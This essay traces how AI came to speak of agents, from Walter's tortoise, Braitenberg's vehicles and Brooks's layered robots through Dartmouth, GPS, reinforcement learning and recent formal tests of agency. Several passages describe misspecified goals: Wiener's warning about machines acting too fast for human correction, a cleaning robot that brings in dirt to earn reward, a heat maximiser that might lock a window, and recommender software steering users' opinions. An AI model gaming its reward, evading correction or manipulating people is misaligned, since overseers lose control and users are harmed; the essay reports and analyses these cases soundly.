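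The tortoise's body also contributed to its behaviour. If lightweight objects stood between the tortoise and a lamp, it butted them aside on its way. After a while it had cleared the floor, and sometimes it seemed to have arranged the objects neatly along the wall, though no part of its circuit was designed for tidying. Walter said this looked very sensible, but he was more careful here than in his remarks about mirrors, and used it as an example of how refined behaviour can come from simple reflexes.

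### Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg systematically explored this gap between mechanism and appearance in his book *Vehicles* (1984), which describes a series of imaginary carts, starting with ones simpler than the tortoise. One design has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and more light on a sensor makes the motor wired to it run faster. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart turns right, away from the lamp. Braitenberg called this fear. If the wires cross, the cart turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, which he called aggression. If the wires run straight but light slows the motors, the cart turns towards the lamp and comes to rest in front of it, which he called love.

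Braitenberg argued that such a machine is easy to invent, but that its wiring is hard to work out from its behaviour, and that people who try tend to assume the machine is more complicated than it is. Walter had made a similar point about his seven cases, the last three of which an observer could identify only by interfering with the system. Unlike many of Walter's, Braitenberg's psychological labels are openly a game with the reader.

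### Brooks's layers

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built real robots on similar lines. Earlier research robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, used their sensors to build a model of the world, planned a path within it and then followed that path. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks complained that these earlier robots were excruciatingly slow and worked only in specially prepared surroundings. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

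*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a controller divided into layers by task. Each layer formed a complete path from sensors to motors, and Brooks left each one unchanged once it worked.

- Level 0 avoids contact. It treats everything the sonar detects as a force pushing the robot away, more strongly at close range, and moves the robot if the total is large. It also stops the robot if something is straight ahead.
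- Level 1 wanders. It picks a new heading every ten seconds or so, bends that heading according to the forces from level 0, and overrides level 0's own steering command.
- Level 2 explores. When the robot has stood idle for a few seconds, it looks for a long open space, blocks the wandering and sends level 1 a heading towards the far end.

Suppose the robot is crossing a room and somebody steps in front of it. Level 2 tracks how far the robot has moved and keeps supplying headings towards the same spot. The person's presence adds a strong sideways push, so the robot swerves. When the person leaves, the push disappears and the robot continues to its destination. It never identifies a person or makes a new plan. If level 2 fails completely, the robot still wanders without hitting things.

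A faulty sonar reading could make level 2 choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The robot then drove toward the wall until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall cancelled out, and it stopped. Shannon's maze exposes the same weakness in pure error correction. Brooks's solution resembled Shannon's counter in that it made level 2 drop the goal and look for another after the robot had been idle for a few seconds.

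In the trials reported in the 1986 paper, the robot spent only a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room, with most of its computing done on a separate machine. Brooks noted that the moving obstacles had been deliberately slow. In 1986 he still called map-making "of crucial importance" and reserved level 3 for it, but by 1991 he argued that complete internal models of the world were impossible to obtain and unnecessary for competent action.

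### What Brooks took from cybernetics

Brooks's 1986 paper credits the economist Herbert Simon with the idea that complex behaviour may just reflect a complex environment, and does not discuss Walter. In 1991 Brooks devoted a section of a paper to cybernetics. He credited Ashby with seeing that an organism and its environment have to be modelled together, and Walter with building robots that showed goal-seeking, homeostasis and learning. He ranked these robots with the imagined machines in the first half-dozen chapters of Braitenberg's book, but noted that Walter's were real. Brooks has recalled building his own version of the tortoise as a young man in Australia after reading Walter's *The Living Brain*.

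Brooks thought the cyberneticians had been held back by the bulk of vacuum tubes and by their lack of a way to describe behaviour in parts, which kept them from building it up from modules. The second criticism fits Walter's published work better than his unpublished notes, which divide the tortoises' behaviour into four named patterns with an order of priority. Boden calls this analysis equivalent to Brooks's architecture.

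Walter's tortoise already had behaviour patterns with priorities, but it was not equivalent to Brooks's robot. When the tortoise avoided an obstacle, it stopped responding to light completely. Brooks's robot ran both behaviours at once and followed a heading that blended the two. Brooks could also add a layer without changing the ones below, whereas Walter would have had to redesign a circuit in which every part did several jobs.

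### Tasks that need a plan

The main dispute was over how far this reactive approach could be extended. A robot that only reacts has trouble with any task in which the right step now depends on a later one, such as fetching a key before walking to a locked door. The basic scheme kept no record of what the robot had already done, so the robot could not carry out a fixed sequence of actions. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh expressed doubt about the approach in the title of a 1991 paper, "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?"

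Brooks replied that most of what people do all day is routine activity, not planning. He also rejected the compromise of putting a conventional planner on top of a reactive system, because he thought it merely pushed the planner's limitations "a bit further into the future". He denied that he had banned representation, despite his best-known title, *Intelligence without Representation*. A later review, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes his answer that he rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals but allowed "partial models of the world". In another paper, Brooks acknowledged the complaint that the approach lacked theoretical justification and set out the challenges it still had to meet.

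His point about routine is persuasive for crossing a room but not for the locked door, since a task may need planning only once a day and still be impossible without it. Most roboticists compromised. By the mid-1990s some were building controllers in three tiers, with reactive skills at the bottom, a planner at the top, and a program in the middle that switched the skills on and off in the right order.

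Learning has since replaced much of the hand-wiring, but controllers are still divided into fast and slow parts. Helix, a controller that the humanoid-robot company Figure announced in February 2025, has a large vision-language model that interprets the scene and instructions seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller network that turns the larger model's output into movements 200 times a second. Internal models have also returned. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To pick up an object, it predicts the results of various possible sequences of movements, chooses the one that should end closest to a picture of the goal, makes the first movement and then predicts again.

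This is much closer to Craik's idea of the mind than to Walter's tortoise, and it goes against what Brooks expected in 1991. But the model is learned and partial, and the robot checks it against the world after every step, which removes much of what he disliked about Shakey. Brooks is still sceptical on other grounds. He argued in a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", that robots trained by watching people will not become dexterous, because video does not record touch.

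## How artificial intelligence came to speak of agents

Brooks had to go back forty years, to Ashby and Walter, to find predecessors because his own field had begun under a name that kept it apart from cybernetics. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, put "artificial intelligence" in the title of a funding proposal in August 1955. Historians usually date the field from the workshop he helped organise there the following summer. Researchers in the field dropped much of the cybernetic vocabulary but still had to work out how a machine can have a goal. By the 1990s, they were calling such a machine an agent in their textbooks.

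### The break at Dartmouth

More than thirty years after inventing the term "artificial intelligence", McCarthy (1989) wrote in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* that he had done so partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

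The first complaint fits Wiener's predictor and Ashby's magnets, but not the Macy group as a whole, which spent more time on the brain as a logic machine than on anything else. McCarthy pointed to a more important difference in the same review. He wrote that Dartmouth was where people first publicly emphasised programming computers instead of building machines, and that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Ashby and MacKay had not thought in those terms. Alan Turing had, in 1950, but few of the founders had read him. In practice, giving the homeostat a new task meant rewiring it, while a programmer could simply write new instructions for a computer.

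*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) did not mention cybernetics, but much of it would have been familiar at a Macy meeting. It listed McCulloch and Pitts among those who had worked on nerve nets. Marvin Minsky, then at Harvard, described a machine that could be trained by trial and error, with a criterion of success or failure, until it showed "goal-seeking" behaviour. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM started from Craik's idea of small-scale models in the mind. Shannon wanted to study information flowing in closed loops, where delay matters, and to design simple brain models together with simple environments, making both more advanced in stages.

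Minsky and McCarthy disagreed with Ashby about trial and error. Minsky thought that a machine without abstractions could get through a complicated environment only by "painfully slow steps". He wanted machines to build an abstract model of their surroundings and test solutions in the model before acting. McCarthy thought that trial and error applied directly to the link between sensing and moving would never produce very complicated behaviour. He thought it had to work at a higher level, as when a person puts a conjecture into words and tests it. Ashby's own estimates of the time needed for blind search support them.

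Rochester's view of chance, however, was closer to Ashby's than to Bigelow's. He asked why a problem-solver shouldn't simply try the possibilities in order of probability. One of his answers was that many scientists working on the same problem can avoid duplicating one another's work by choosing at random, whereas dividing the work systematically would require impossibly detailed communication. He admitted that nobody had proved randomness necessary.

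Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, writes that the workshop produced no dramatic advances but distinguished the new field from several related efforts. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, goes further, saying the workshop committed much of early artificial intelligence to symbols. This claim fits what followed better than it fits the plan, which gives about as much space to nerve nets, training and randomness as to language and logic.

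### People who belonged to both circles

The break with cybernetics was also less complete in person than on paper. Ray Solomonoff, who stayed for the whole workshop and took notes, listed Shannon, McCulloch, Ashby and Bigelow among the participants, and Bigelow gave a talk in August. Most people came only briefly. MacKay had planned to spend the whole summer there but never arrived. Shannon and McCarthy had also edited *Automata Studies* (1956), which included papers by Ashby and MacKay. The computer had come out of the same surroundings. A column in *Communications of the ACM* notes that people viewed the first modern computers as thinking machines, amid the ideas that Wiener was about to name cybernetics.

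Oliver Selfridge connects the two groups most directly. He studied mathematics under Wiener at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and shared rooms with Walter Pitts. In Husbands's *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*, he recalls meeting Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California, around 1954. After they talked for a few hours, Newell "turned on fully to AI". Selfridge also recalls that he and Minsky ran a session on AI at a computer conference in Los Angeles in 1955, a year before Dartmouth, and that Newell gave one of the papers.

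Wiener's circle had already broken up by then. In 1952 he stopped speaking to McCulloch, Pitts and Selfridge over a family accusation that Selfridge called absolutely false. The split was a great loss to cybernetics at MIT and had nothing to do with the merits of analogue feedback.

Early artificial intelligence researchers knew members of the cybernetics group, but it is harder to establish that the group influenced them. Minsky told McCarthy that neither Wiener nor von Neumann had influenced him, because he disagreed with their ideas, though he did acknowledge McCulloch and Pitts. Selfridge told Husbands that the ideas of cybernetics are present in artificial intelligence but that the focus is different, with learning at the centre. Another Macy guest, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, spoke at the seventh conference and in the early 1960s ran the Pentagon research office that began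 to fund work on artificial intelligence on a large scale.

### Who first said "agent"

The usual story about the word "agent" comes from Alan Kay, who designed the programming language Smalltalk. In *Scientific American* in 1984, he reported that McCarthy had the idea of an agent in the mid-1950s and that Selfridge coined the term a few years later, when both were at MIT. They had in mind a program that would accept a goal, work out the necessary computer operations, and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck.

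The dates roughly fit Kay's account. McCarthy moved to MIT in 1958 and that year, at a meeting near London, described the Advice Taker, a proposed program that would reason from statements its user gave it. If told that its user was at a desk at home and wanted to be at the airport, it would deduce that the user should walk to the car and drive. This is close to what Kay described, but McCarthy called it a program. The word "agent" does not appear in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal either. At the same meeting, Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition system whose components he called demons.

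Later sources repeat parts of the story without adding evidence. *Oliver G. Selfridge ’45*, a 2008 obituary in The Tech, credits Selfridge with coining "intelligent agents" for software that observes and responds to changes in its environment. *Agents*, a page from a thesis on computer interfaces, credits McCarthy with the idea but relies on two much later books, at least one of which probably derives from Kay. Selfridge did not mention the word in his 2006 interview, though nobody asked him about it.

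The best early evidence favours Selfridge as the source of the idea. In 1968 Licklider and the computer scientist Robert Taylor described a program that would run on a computer network and handle minor business for its "principal", the legal term for the person an agent acts for. They named it OLIVER after Selfridge, whom they called the originator of the concept. Kay may be right that Selfridge supplied the word, but he seems to give Selfridge too little credit by attributing the idea to McCarthy. None of these accounts cites a document from the 1950s in which McCarthy or Selfridge uses the term.

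The word "agent" has long been ambiguous. In philosophy it means someone who acts, and in law it means someone who acts for somebody else. Network engineers took up the second sense. *The Etymology of "Agent" and "Proxy" in Computer Networking Discourse* (1998) explains that a "manager" program supervises the "agent" programs on other machines, and that the two words show which program is subordinate. Computer scientists adopted a word that covers both having a purpose and serving one, a distinction Jonas had insisted on.

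### Error correction in symbols

Researchers kept using the idea of feedback after the name changed from cybernetics to artificial intelligence. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram proposed that behaviour is built from units they called TOTE, for test, operate, test, exit. They openly presented this as a version of the "cybernetic hypothesis", their term for the idea that the feedback loop is the basic building block of the nervous system.

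*Plans and the Structure of Behavior* illustrates a feedback loop with the example of hammering a nail. A person tests whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes the nail if it sticks up, and tests again, stopping when it is flush. If the nail sticks out 3 centimetres and each blow drives it in by 1, this takes three blows and four tests. Striking can itself be made of smaller loops, one that raises the hammer and one that brings it down, so a whole plan can be a hierarchy of loops.

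Unlike a thermostat, which never finishes, a TOTE unit has an "exit" and hands control to the next unit once its test succeeds. Miller and his co-authors accordingly said the arrows in their diagrams could stand for energy, information or control (which instruction comes next). McCulloch's group had made the step from energy to information, and the step to control came from computer programming.

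They drew heavily on Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw, who had been developing the General Problem Solver, or GPS, since 1957. Simon knew feedback theory well, having published a paper in 1952 that applied the theory of servomechanisms to controlling factory production. GPS worked on symbols, by a method called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and choose the most important difference.
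2. Look up an operation that can reduce a difference of that kind.
3. If the operation is possible now, carry it out and return to step 1.
4. If it isn't, make the missing condition a new goal and start on that first.

One of its logic problems shows the first three steps. Let R stand for "it is raining", P for "Paul is at home" and Q for "Quentin is at home". GPS had to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R", using only permitted rules.

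| Present statement | Difference from the goal | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | The two main parts are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "and" |
| (If not P then Q) and R | The left part has "if … then" where the goal has "or" | Replace "if not P then Q" with "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stop |

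Newell and Simon illustrated the fourth step with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start because it needs a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a goal. He telephones a repair shop because it has batteries, even though the call brings him no nearer to the school.

Step 4 therefore lets GPS get past obstacles that defeat simple error correction, such as a partition in Shannon's maze. GPS can temporarily increase the difference if that removes the obstacle to a required operation.

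The General Problem Solver (GPS) needs much more from its designers than a thermostat does. A thermostat's error is a positive or negative number, which is enough to determine the correction. GPS works with different kinds of differences, and its designers have to list them, rank them and specify which operations affect each one. GPS also corrected its errors in memory, where nothing moves unless the program moves it. A robot that made a plan this way and then carried it out without looking again would be like the snake that cannot change its strike once it has begun. Brooks's criticism of the early planning robots was largely about this problem.

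Feedback and the General Problem Solver (GPS) both start with a goal that somebody has already chosen. Ferreira observes that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once a target is active, but not which of several possible targets becomes active. GPS could create subgoals, but only to solve the problem its users had given it. McCulloch's inhibitory circuits had been an attempt to explain how a system selects among possible targets.

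### From holding steady to getting more

In a 1972 report, A. Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, disputed Ashby's explanation of behaviour by homeostasis. He held that a brain primarily seeks a maximum rather than a steady state, and that it keeps quantities such as body temperature steady only as a means to that. He called such a system a heterostat, in contrast to a homeostat. In his theory, every nerve cell works to get as much excitation and as little inhibition as it can. If a cell fires and further excitation follows, the connections that made it fire grow stronger.

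In the late 1970s, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton worked on a project at the University of Massachusetts to explore Klopf's theory. Their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), which they dedicated to Klopf's memory, credits him with noticing that most research on learning machines had turned to learning from correct examples and had lost the idea of a system that wants something from its environment. Sutton and Barto kept the idea of maximising but applied it mainly to a whole agent instead of to single nerve cells. They also drew on the mathematics of optimal control and on older psychology.

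In their scheme, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of its future rewards, usually with later ones counting for less:

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. A constant reward of *r* forever is worth *r*/(1 − *γ*).

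In reinforcement learning, an agent and its environment form a feedback loop. Sutton and Barto explained in a footnote that they wrote "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", because more readers would understand the words. "Agent" therefore began in this field as another name for a controller. But a reward gives less guidance than an error signal. It measures how well things went without showing which action would have been better, so the agent has to try alternatives, as the finger in Shannon's maze-solving machine did.

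Two heating systems show how maximising a reward differs from holding a set temperature. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and a heater at full power eventually brings the room to 35. A thermostat set to 20 runs the heater about 57 per cent of the time. A second system receives a reward each hour equal to the room's temperature. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, staying at 20 degrees gives a total discounted reward of 200 and staying at 35 gives 350, so the system learns to run the heater at full power all the time.

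If someone opens a window, the heater at full power can only bring the room to 28 degrees. The thermostat keeps the room at about 20 by running the heater 71 per cent of the time. The second system is already running the heater at full power, so it can no longer regulate the temperature, which falls by 7 degrees. More heat always counts as an improvement by its measure, so it would switch on a second heater if it could.

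Regulation is a special case of maximising, in which the reward is highest at a fixed point. If the reward is minus the square of a room's distance from 20 degrees, it is 0 at 20 and −225 at 35, so the maximiser tries to hold the room at 20. Wiener's wartime predictor similarly minimised a squared error. A capable maximiser with the temperature reward might also lock the window to make future deviations less likely, whereas a thermostat can only switch the heater on or off.

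Selfridge disliked the emphasis on finding a maximum. "But we don't optimize, we improve," he told Husbands, because "the best" implies a world that stays still. He also criticised relying on a single evaluation function and wanted several purposes at different levels, each with its own way of judging success. A designer can always combine several purposes into one reward, but must first decide how much each is worth relative to the others. McCulloch thought a nervous system could do without such a common scale.

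### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener saw a danger in machines that pursue goals well. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" (*Science*, May 1960), he discussed Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat Samuel himself. He compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In one story, a couple wish for 200 pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

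Norbert Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast, or too irrevocably, for anyone to intervene, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The warning applies his theory of feedback to the people in charge. They are the part of the loop that corrects the machine, and their correction is useless once the action is complete.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. He argued that a machine is not a genie, because it has no will and nothing comes out of it except what people put in. He was right about the draughts program, but this hardly answers Wiener, who was concerned with what people put in. The couple's wish causes trouble because it is carried out exactly.

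Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of what became the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, described a cleaning robot judged by how much dirt it cleans up. A clever robot would bring in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up quickly. They warned that "you often get what you ask for" and recommended measuring how clean the floor is instead.

Such mistakes do more harm when a system maximises. A thermostat set to 25 by accident makes the room stuffy, but a system rewarded for every extra degree will produce as much heat as the equipment can.

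### Three definitions and a thermostat

By the mid-1990s so many people were using the word "agent" that several tried to define it. Russell and Norvig gave the broadest definition, which covers anything that "can be viewed as" sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat fits this definition, and Roli's slides *Intelligent agents*, which come from Russell and Norvig's book, list thermostats alongside humans and robots. A calculator's square-root function also fits, with keystrokes as its perceptions. A clock counts too, as a "degenerate" agent that perceives nothing, although Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had used the clock as an example of a machine without purpose.

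The phrase "can be viewed as" leaves the judgment to an observer, much as "may be interpreted" did in 1943. Russell and Norvig defended this by calling the notion of an agent a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. This protects their definition from counterexamples like Taylor's, since it doesn't matter whether the clock counts as an agent, but it also means that calling something an agent conveys very little about it.

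In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig introduce goals only when they define a rational agent, which does whatever it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. They insist that outside observers set this measure, and add that the agent need not represent its goals at all. Powers held nearly the opposite view, that the goal is a value inside the system. One of Russell and Norvig's examples is a refinery controller that reads temperatures and pressures and adjusts valves to maximise purity, yield and safety. Apart from the maximising, this controller would have been familiar to an engineer of the 1940s.

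Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two British computer scientists, asked for more in 1995. Under what they called the weak notion of agency, an agent has four properties:

- Autonomy: it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state.
- Social ability: it interacts with other agents through some kind of language.
- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes.
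- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and does not merely respond.

Wooldridge and Jennings described a weak notion of agency, which requires autonomy, social ability, reactivity and initiative. A thermostat has autonomy and reactivity in a small way, but it has no social ability, and it is doubtful whether it takes any initiative. They also described a strong notion, which adds mental terms such as belief and intention. Rosenblueth and Bigelow had objected to this kind of language at the eighth Macy meeting.

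Wooldridge's later chapter *Intelligent Agents*, which has the same title as Russell and Norvig's, divides the list differently. It defines an agent as a computer system, situated in an environment, that can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Any control system can count as an agent under this definition, and Wooldridge's first example is a thermostat. A thermostat is not an *intelligent* agent, however, because that also requires reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability.

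Much of Wooldridge's discussion restates the idea of feedback. He writes that an ordinary computer procedure is goal-directed because its author meant it to achieve something, but it keeps running without adjusting when the world changes. A system that only reacts never stays with a goal long enough to reach it. A good agent pursues its goal while checking that its actions are working and that the goal still makes sense. The first check is the old distinction between a homing torpedo, which corrects its course, and a striking snake, which does not. The second is new, since a torpedo cannot decide that its target no longer matters. Wooldridge considered the problem of balancing goal-directed and reactive behaviour essentially unsolved.

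The closest restatement of cybernetics came in 1996, when Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined what separates an agent from an ordinary program. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) quotes their six-part definition. Each part can be checked against a thermostat.

| Clause | Does a thermostat pass? | Relation to feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Situated within an environment and part of it | Yes, it sits in the room it heats | Needed for a loop through the outside world |
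| Senses that environment | Yes, its temperature | The input |
| Acts on it | Yes, through the heater | The output |
| Over time | Yes | A loop has to keep running |
| In pursuit of its own agenda | Only if a set temperature is enough | The goal, which feedback needs but does not supply |
| So as to affect what it senses in the future | Yes | Feedback itself |

Franklin and Graesser accepted that the thermostat is an agent and placed it at the bottom of the range, with people at the top. They separated agents from ordinary programs mainly by the last clause of their definition, which requires that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program takes in data and puts out payments, but its output does not normally affect what it takes in next, so it is only a program. The calculator fails for the same reason, although it passes Russell and Norvig's test.

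The phrase "its own agenda" is the definition's weak point. A householder chose the 20 degrees, and Jonas would have said that the agenda is the householder's. Franklin and Graesser did not explain what makes an agenda a system's own, and without that explanation the clause adds little to the others. Miehling and colleagues cite a broader argument, published in 2009 by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others, that many definitions of this kind depend on terms such as "action" and "goal" without defining them.

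## Present tests of whether a system is an agent

Since Franklin and Graesser's 1996 definition, researchers have proposed more exact tests of whether a system is an agent. Some researchers check whether people predict a system better by assuming that it has a goal. Others change the effects of the system's actions and watch whether it adapts, or check whether it keeps itself in existence. The tests give different results even for the thermostat.

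### Prediction as the test

From the 1970s on, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it. We predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. We can better predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to win and will choose a good move, which he called the intentional stance. Saying that the stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't help, because it doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense.

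This seems to make agency depend on the observer. A being that could calculate the motion of every atom would never need the intentional stance, so for that being there might be no agents. Dennett replied that such a being would miss a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. It could predict the finger movements a stockbroker makes to order shares without noticing that a phone call or an email would have placed the same order.

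In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as either a device, which follows a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, or an agent, which pursues a goal with occasional mistakes. They give the two descriptions equal odds at the start and use Bayes' rule to update the odds after each move the system makes.

In a simplified example, something makes ten moves on a grid, nine of them towards a lamp. The agent model gives a move towards the lamp a probability of 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three directions. A random model gives each direction a probability of 0.25.

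- Agent model: 0.9⁹ × (0.1 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.0129
- Random model: 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

The odds favor the agent model over pure chance by about 13,500 to 1, but pure chance is a weak alternative. Suppose the lamp was due east the whole time. A model of a clockwork toy that goes east nine times in ten, and otherwise goes in one of the other directions at random, gives every move the same probability as the agent model does. The odds between those two models are still even after ten moves.

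Moving the lamp to the west separates the two hypotheses, because each further step towards it multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 27 (0.9 divided by 0.033). But a device whose rule is "step towards the light" would also follow the lamp, so the odds between it and the agent are even again. Wiener's moth is roughly such a device, and we cannot tell from any record of its path whether it wants the light or merely turns towards it.

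Orseau and colleagues would settle such ties by giving shorter descriptions a higher starting probability. For a thermostat, "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short, so the thermostat remains a borderline case. They contrast it with the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, that picks moves without looking ahead. Like a thermostat, this part only reacts, but its rule is a huge list of numbers, while the description "it wants to win at go" is very short.

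Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated triangle moving among walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. In the agent models, the triangle headed for one of the balloons. The odds below are calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
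|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | At least tens of millions to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| A 66-step route to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents may change goals | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
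| The same path, if agents may not change goals | Device | 1 trillion to 1 |

The last two rows describe the same path, but the verdict reverses, with extremely high confidence both times, because the observer changed an assumption about whether agents can change their minds. The verdict also depends on the list of possible goals. Only balloons counted as goals, so the triangle that turned at walls could not score as an agent whose goal was to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows.

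### Agency and frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no test can avoid such choices. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that each of its four ingredients depends on a decision by the observer.

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity.
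- **Being the source of the action.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. But whether a causal model identifies a source of action depends on which variables someone put in it.
- **A goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. More formally, a reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a system does.
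- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

The last point is the weakest, since it may only show that "adaptive" has two meanings. The comparison to frames of reference also has a problem. A car's speed depends on the frame, but physicists can convert between frames, and they agree about how fast two cars are approaching each other. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion. They call the observer's choices arbitrary and acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical so far.

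They do suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains best. This is also Dennett's answer, and it makes the choice much less arbitrary. It rules out the rock's supposed goal, because assuming the rock has one adds nothing to what physics already predicts. The boundary is harder to settle this way, because "the person with the stick" and "the person" may both predict well.

### Changing what the actions do

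*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper criticizes the test of Orseau and colleagues, which considers only what a system actually does and so may mistake an object that happens to suit a purpose for an agent. Its example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent under the causal definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

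Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice should head left in order to end up on the right. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would not change, although the two mice behaved identically before.

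The same method can distinguish a goal from a means. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has any reason to respond to changes in the ice, because its position was only a means to getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that its heater is altered to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement-learning system usually counts as an agent, but the frozen policy usually does not. The definition is close to Larry Wright's view that behaviour has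 a goal if it occurs because it tends to bring the goal about.

The definition also divides the machines of the 1940s and 1950s, although Kenton and colleagues list Wiener and Ashby together. Plain negative feedback is not enough to pass the test, so the moth fails. It keeps fleeing from the light when its connections are reversed. Ultrastability is enough, because an ultrastable machine such as the homeostat searches for new settings on its own when somebody reverses a connection.

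*Discovering Agents* can also be used to check whether a system is trying to influence people. In 2021 Tom Everitt, one of its co-authors, and colleagues proposed making recommendation software safer by rewarding it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks. But if that model was learned from past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to the recommendations would change the model and then the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that such software may still be steering people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

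*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the result of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on an arbitrary modelling choice. The method uses extra variables that describe how each ordinary variable works, such as how slippery the ice is. It finds an agent in the mouse example only when these variables are included, although the models with and without them are essentially the same. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. If someone leaves the cheese out of the model, the method labels the mouse's position as the goal. The method also merges a person and a robot into a single agent if they share a goal.

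A defender of the causal test can reply that the choice of variables only determines which experiment to run, and that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. That makes the test less dependent on the observer than the Bayesian one, where an assumption about changing goals could reverse the conclusion drawn from data already collected. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree and scores a system by how well assuming a goal predicts its behavior, which is a causal version of Dennett's idea.

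### What a capable agent must know

An agent can choose well after a change only if it has some information about what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals has such information, and that an observer can extract it from the agent's choices alone.

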